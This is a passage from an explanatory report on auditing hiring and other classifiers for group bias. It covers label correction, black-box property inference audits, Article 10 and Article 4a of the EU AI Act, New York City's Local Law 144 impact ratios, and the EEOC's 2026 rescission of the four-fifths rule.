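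| Changing uncertain decisions to equalise average error rates | Mixed | Mixed | No help |
| Randomly changing decisions to equalise both error rates | No help | No help | No help |
| Replacing some scores with the group average | No help | Harms | Harms |

Reweighing and removing the group column were the safest choices here, but they were helped by nearly equal pass rates in the original data and by the fact that sex was probably hard to infer from the other features. Methods that change labels or decisions in only one direction did badly after self-selection, because that selection had already made men look better than they were.

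Several corrections improved both accuracy and fairness on the clean data, although researchers often report that making a classifier fairer makes it less accurate. Legast and colleagues argue that this trade-off can appear because the test has the same bias that the correction is meant to remove.

### Combining the two audits

An employer with both a data audit and a balanced test can end up in one of four situations.

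| Recorded base rates | Gap on the balanced test | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Yes | The classifier learned the difference, or one group is harder to classify | Retrain on corrected records |
| Different | No | Strong features, weak proxies, too small a test, or equal harm to both groups | Examine the scores, try other cut-offs, and compare error rates with a model trained on corrected records |
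| Equal | Yes | Wrong labels, less informative features, too few examples, or a pattern from pretraining | Recheck some labels, then vary the features, the amount of data and the pretrained model one at a time |
| Equal | No | No sign of a problem for these groups at this cut-off | Test smaller subgroups, and repeat the test when the applicants change |

In the first situation, the faulty records are not necessarily the cause of the gap. If retraining on corrected records closes the gap in each of several training runs, the classifier had learned it from the faulty records. If the gap remains, it has another cause, such as features that are less informative about Bs.

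Changing the training procedure as well as the records helps to separate their effects. Suppose the usual procedure produces a gap of 22 points between groups when trained on the old records and another procedure produces 10, but neither produces a gap when trained on corrected records. The gap then depends on the old records, and changing the procedure changes its size. If the second procedure still produced a gap with corrected records, it would have a fault of its own.

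Finding no difference between groups in a classifier trained on skewed records can be reassuring if the features are strong. It is less reassuring if the classifier has become equally inaccurate for all groups, as happened with the mislabelled COMPAS records, or if the groups' scores still differ in ways that would matter at another cut-off.

Records with equal base rates can also contain serious labelling errors. Suppose the manager marks 150 of the 500 qualified Bs as unqualified and 150 of the 500 unqualified Bs as qualified, at random. The records still show that 50% of Bs are qualified, but a model that fits these records exactly gives every B a score between 30% and 70%. With a cut-off of 50%, the model treats the groups the same. If the employer raises the cut-off to 75%, it will hire 67% of the qualified As and none of the Bs.

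The work test predicts the recorded labels much less well for Bs than for As, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that Bs are harder to assess. Rechecking a random sample of labels would reveal the real cause.

If rechecking every label is impractical, Yao and Liu's influence method can suggest which to check first. In one test, they flipped labels in the Adult data at rates that depended on the person's group. Their method found wrong labels more reliably than random checks did, and correcting the labels it flagged reduced the disparity after retraining. Some flagged records may be accurate, though, because the method looks for records whose change would make the model fairer.

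### When the auditor can't see the records

Journalists and outside researchers often can't get a company's training data, but they may be able to send cases to its model and see the answers. That would let them run a balanced test and perhaps infer something about the training data.

Security researchers call this property inference. In the original version, someone has a model and two candidate training distributions, which might differ in their share of women, and has to guess which one the model's training data came from. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes a later variant, which is to guess whether a group appeared in the training data at all.

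Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, turned the idea into an audit for underrepresentation. It relies on overfitting, the tendency of models to do better on cases that resemble their training examples. The method works as follows:

1. Train a "shadow" model with the company's algorithm on data that contain the groups in the right proportions.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the shadow model from the company's model by their average accuracy on batches of test cases.
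3. Measure whether this classifier works better on one group's cases than on the other's.
4. Repeat the procedure with two models that both learned from correctly proportioned data, to see how large a difference chance can produce.
5. Suspect underrepresentation if the company's model gives a larger difference than 90% of those chance results.

The researchers tested this on models that predicted Californians' incomes and models that predicted doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The correct proportions were half and half. The table shows how often the method ranked a model trained on skewed proportions as more suspicious than one trained on correct proportions, so random guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the detection rate for the income models at a 10% false alarm rate.

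| Share of training data from the larger group | Income, men and women | Warfarin, white and Asian patients | Skewed income models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 | 41% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 24% |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 15% |

The method can detect when a group is nearly absent from the training data, but it is almost useless for milder imbalances. On the income data, it did much better than checking for lower accuracy in one group. When men made up 90% of the training data, the models were slightly more accurate for women, so the simpler check wrongly indicated that men were underrepresented. But for photographs of white and non-white faces, the simpler check worked better.

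An auditor has to be careful with a positive result. If one company in ten had a training set that was 90% male and the others had correct proportions, fewer than half of the flagged companies would have skewed data. Juarez and colleagues acknowledge they didn't estimate how common such imbalances are. The auditor also has to know the company's algorithm and what proportions would be correct.

The larger limitation is that this audit checks only whether the groups' sizes have changed, and assumes that the mix of features and labels within each group is correct. The employer's mislabelled file would pass this audit because it has 1,000 people from each group, even though most of the qualified Bs have the wrong label. A balanced test of the classifier would find the resulting gap directly.

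Even so, Juarez and colleagues make a good case for having outsiders look for causes. If a model is less accurate for one group, the company can claim that the task is harder for that group. Evidence that the group was missing from the training data weakens this excuse and gives the company something specific to fix.

Methods for classifiers may not work on large language models. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) notes that language models differ greatly from classifiers in architecture, training and data. The texts that a model can be made to reproduce from its training data are typically unrepresentative, so counting how often each group appears in them could give badly wrong results.

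*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference, which companies might oppose on privacy grounds, generally poses little risk to people's privacy, because learning that 90% of a training set is male reveals nothing about any particular man in it. The main exception is data from one person or a few, such as the health measurements on a phone that helps to train a shared model. A property of that data set can also be a fact about the phone's owner.

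## What laws and standards require auditors to examine

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor New York City's Local Law 144 requires a balanced test. The AI Act mainly regulates the data that developers use, while Local Law 144 makes employers publish how often a hiring tool selects people from each group.

### Article 10 of the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 10 covers how providers, the companies that develop these systems, must handle three kinds of data. According to the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, providers use training data to fit the model, validation data to tune it, and testing data to check the system independently before it goes on the market.

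Providers must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning all these data, and must set out what they assume the data measure. They must examine the data for possible biases and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If a system doesn't involve training a model, these requirements apply only to the testing data.

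Auditors have good reason to examine more than the training data. In the mammogram experiment, wrong labels in the validation data led to a cut-off that missed many more cases in one group.

### Whom the data must represent

Article 10 requires the data to suit the people and setting for which the provider intends the system. The employer's old records might therefore be representative in the first city, where 20% of B applicants are qualified, while a balanced test set might be representative in the second, where half of them are. In the first city, the provider would need a test set with unequal base rates, but it could still compare the groups' true and false positive rates.

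This duty works best for detecting people missing from the data. If three-quarters of the qualified Bs are missing, Bs make up 38% of the employer's file but half of the applicants, a gap the provider could easily notice. Making the groups the same size is not enough, though. If the provider adds 375 more Bs from the same skewed source, the file will have 1,000 people from each group but still show only 20% of Bs as qualified. The provider also has to use outside evidence to check the share of positive labels in each group.

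Counting people would not reveal the prejudiced manager's wrong labels. The duty to avoid errors covers those labels, but the provider would have to recheck some of them to find the errors. Rechecking would not have helped with the US health care algorithm, because the recorded costs were correct. The duty to state what the data measure is more useful there, because the developer would have to defend using costs as a proxy for illness.

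Ceccon and colleagues note that influential laws and standards treat representation as central to preventing discrimination. Their experiments suggest that providers should spend at least as much effort on checking labels as on representation.

### Which biases count

Article 10 covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It especially emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as when an employer trains next year's classifier on the people this year's classifier selected.

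A provider can't always judge the likely effect of a bias from the data alone, because the effect also depends on the learning procedure. The provider would have to train a model and test it to find out.

Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to test systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must, "when appropriate", describe how well the system performs for particular groups. Neither article specifies a fairness measure or requires equal results.

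Ceccon and colleagues consider the policy wording on bias rather vague. They accept that this allows flexibility, but it also leaves developers unsure how much checking would satisfy the law. Their Data Bias Profile is one attempt to make the checks more precise.

### Late standards and later deadlines

Technical standards could provide some of the missing detail. Providers who follow an official European standard can generally presume that they comply with the requirements it covers. But these standards are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delay as one reason complying has been harder than expected.

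The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 10. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use before these dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an older classifier that had learned a wrong offset without having to check its data under Article 10.

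Ceccon and colleagues cite the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines data bias as properties of data that, if unaddressed, lead to AI systems performing better or worse for different groups. Because this definition depends on how AI systems perform, an auditor can't fully apply it without considering what a model would learn from the data.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

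To compare groups, a provider has to know who belongs to each one. EU law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but sex and age are not in this category. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which the Omnibus moved from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must secure the data, limit who sees them, and record why they needed them. They may not pass the data to anyone else, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

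Article 4a also extends this exception to deployers, such as employers using a tool they bought, and to providers of other AI systems. The article doesn't require them to look for bias. The European Union included them because deployers can also cause bias, and because tools outside the high-risk category can shut people out of public services. The exception already applies, so providers can prepare before the Article 10 duties begin.

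Europe's data protection authorities raised concerns about this part of the original proposal in January 2026, according to Mondaq. They supported making the Act easier to apply, but not if that weakened people's right to data protection.

The first condition should not prevent a check for wrong labels, since synthetic data can't show whether a manager misjudged real people. But the ban on sharing could make it hard to give an outside auditor data on applicants' ethnicity. Deleting the data would make it harder to repeat a test when the applicants change, and to use corrections that adjust each applicant's score by group.

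### New York City's impact ratio

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The city's rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, bases the audit on this measure:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

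Auditors calculate the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. On the balanced test, the employer's classifier selects half of group A and a third of group B, so the impact ratio for group B is 0.67.

The next table gives the ratio under each of the three possible explanations for the employer's records. Each classifier fits its records exactly and uses the group column. Half of the B applicants are qualified in the first two rows, and 20% are qualified in the last.

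| Why the records show 20% of Bs as qualified | Bs' share of the records | Selection rates, A / B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the qualified Bs are missing | 38% | 50% / 33% | 0.67 |
| The manager mislabelled 60% of the qualified Bs | 50% | 50% / 0% | 0 |
| Only 20% of Bs are qualified | 50% | 50% / 16% | 0.32 |

The ratio reflects the effect of the wrong labels, while a count of the people in the records does not. But the ratio is lower in the last row, where the scores are accurate, than in the first row, where they are too low for Bs. A regulator who investigated the lowest ratios first would check the accurate records before the ones with missing people.

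Different causes can also produce the same ratio. If 26% of the Bs were qualified and the employer used group A's cut-off for everyone, the classifier would have no offset, but the employer would select 34% of the Bs and the ratio would again be 0.67.

One advantage of the ratio is that, like any comparison of selection rates, it doesn't depend on the labels.

For tools that produce scores, the required calculation replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. In the first row of the table, with equal numbers of applicants from each group, 58.4% of As and 41.6% of Bs would score above the median, a ratio of 0.71. But if the employer interviewed only people whose estimated chance of being qualified was over 90%, it would select 23.9% of As and 10.8% of Bs, a ratio of 0.45. The published ratio could therefore make the tool look much less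 unequal than it is in use.

### Which data an audit may use

The audit must normally use historical data, which come from employers' actual use of the tool. Auditors may pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on other employers' data if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. Any other data count as test data, which are allowed only when there are too few historical data for a statistically significant audit. A balanced test built from work trials would count as test data. An employer with enough historical data could still run such a test, but couldn't use it to satisfy the law.

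After receiving public comments, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection changed the calculation for scores and clarified the rules on data and shared audits, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Some critics wanted more, including one who asked in the department's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* for a clear definition of an adequate audit, preferably one that looked beyond impact ratios.

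### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public collection of audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing groups by sex alone.

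In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that all these applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had rejected them all. In this extreme case, which they consider unlikely, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

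About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data, and some auditors had generated random scores, which don't show how the tool treats people. When auditors pooled historical data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that published the audit.

The audits are also narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, found that they measure only one type of bias, and only by race and gender, so it calls them "disparate impact" audits.

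Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The rest may still have complied with the law, since employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrules other conclusions. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes state bills that would also cover tools when human managers play the main role.

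Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by New York's State Comptroller. City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the right department. That department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes.

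### The four-fifths rule and US federal policy

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but people often compare the results with 0.8. This benchmark, called the four-fifths rule, comes from federal employment guidelines issued in 1978. Agencies applying it generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the benchmark only a rule of thumb.

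The employer's classifier has a ratio of 0.67, which is below the benchmark. A classifier that had learned half of the offset would select 42% of Bs on the balanced test, for a ratio of 0.83. It would pass despite a 10-point gap in true positive rates.

On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Employers can still be liable under the Civil Rights Act for disparate impact, meaning a practice that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage, even unintentionally. Before the vote, the National Law Review noted that the EEOC had said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the Uniform Guidelines.

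The commission also voted that day to stop requiring companies to report the demographic make-up of their workforce, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies to report demographic* (2026). New York's rule takes its racial and sex categories from those company reports, so the city may have to define them itself.

The Justice Department had concluded in June that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the department objected that employers could be liable for unequal effects alone, which would pressure them to take race into account. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that it requires a hiring tool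 to measure what the job needs and that workers have few other legal protections when automated tools go wrong.

The Justice Department would require people who sue to show that the practice itself caused the disparity. An impact ratio can't establish the cause, but a balanced test and a comparison with a classifier trained on corrected records could provide evidence of it.

They would also have to identify a less harmful alternative that works equally well. In the hiring example, the obvious alternative is to use group A's cut-off for everyone. This makes the classifier less accurate for Bs on the old records but more accurate among new applicants in the second city. Whether the alternative works equally well could therefore depend on which test a court accepts.
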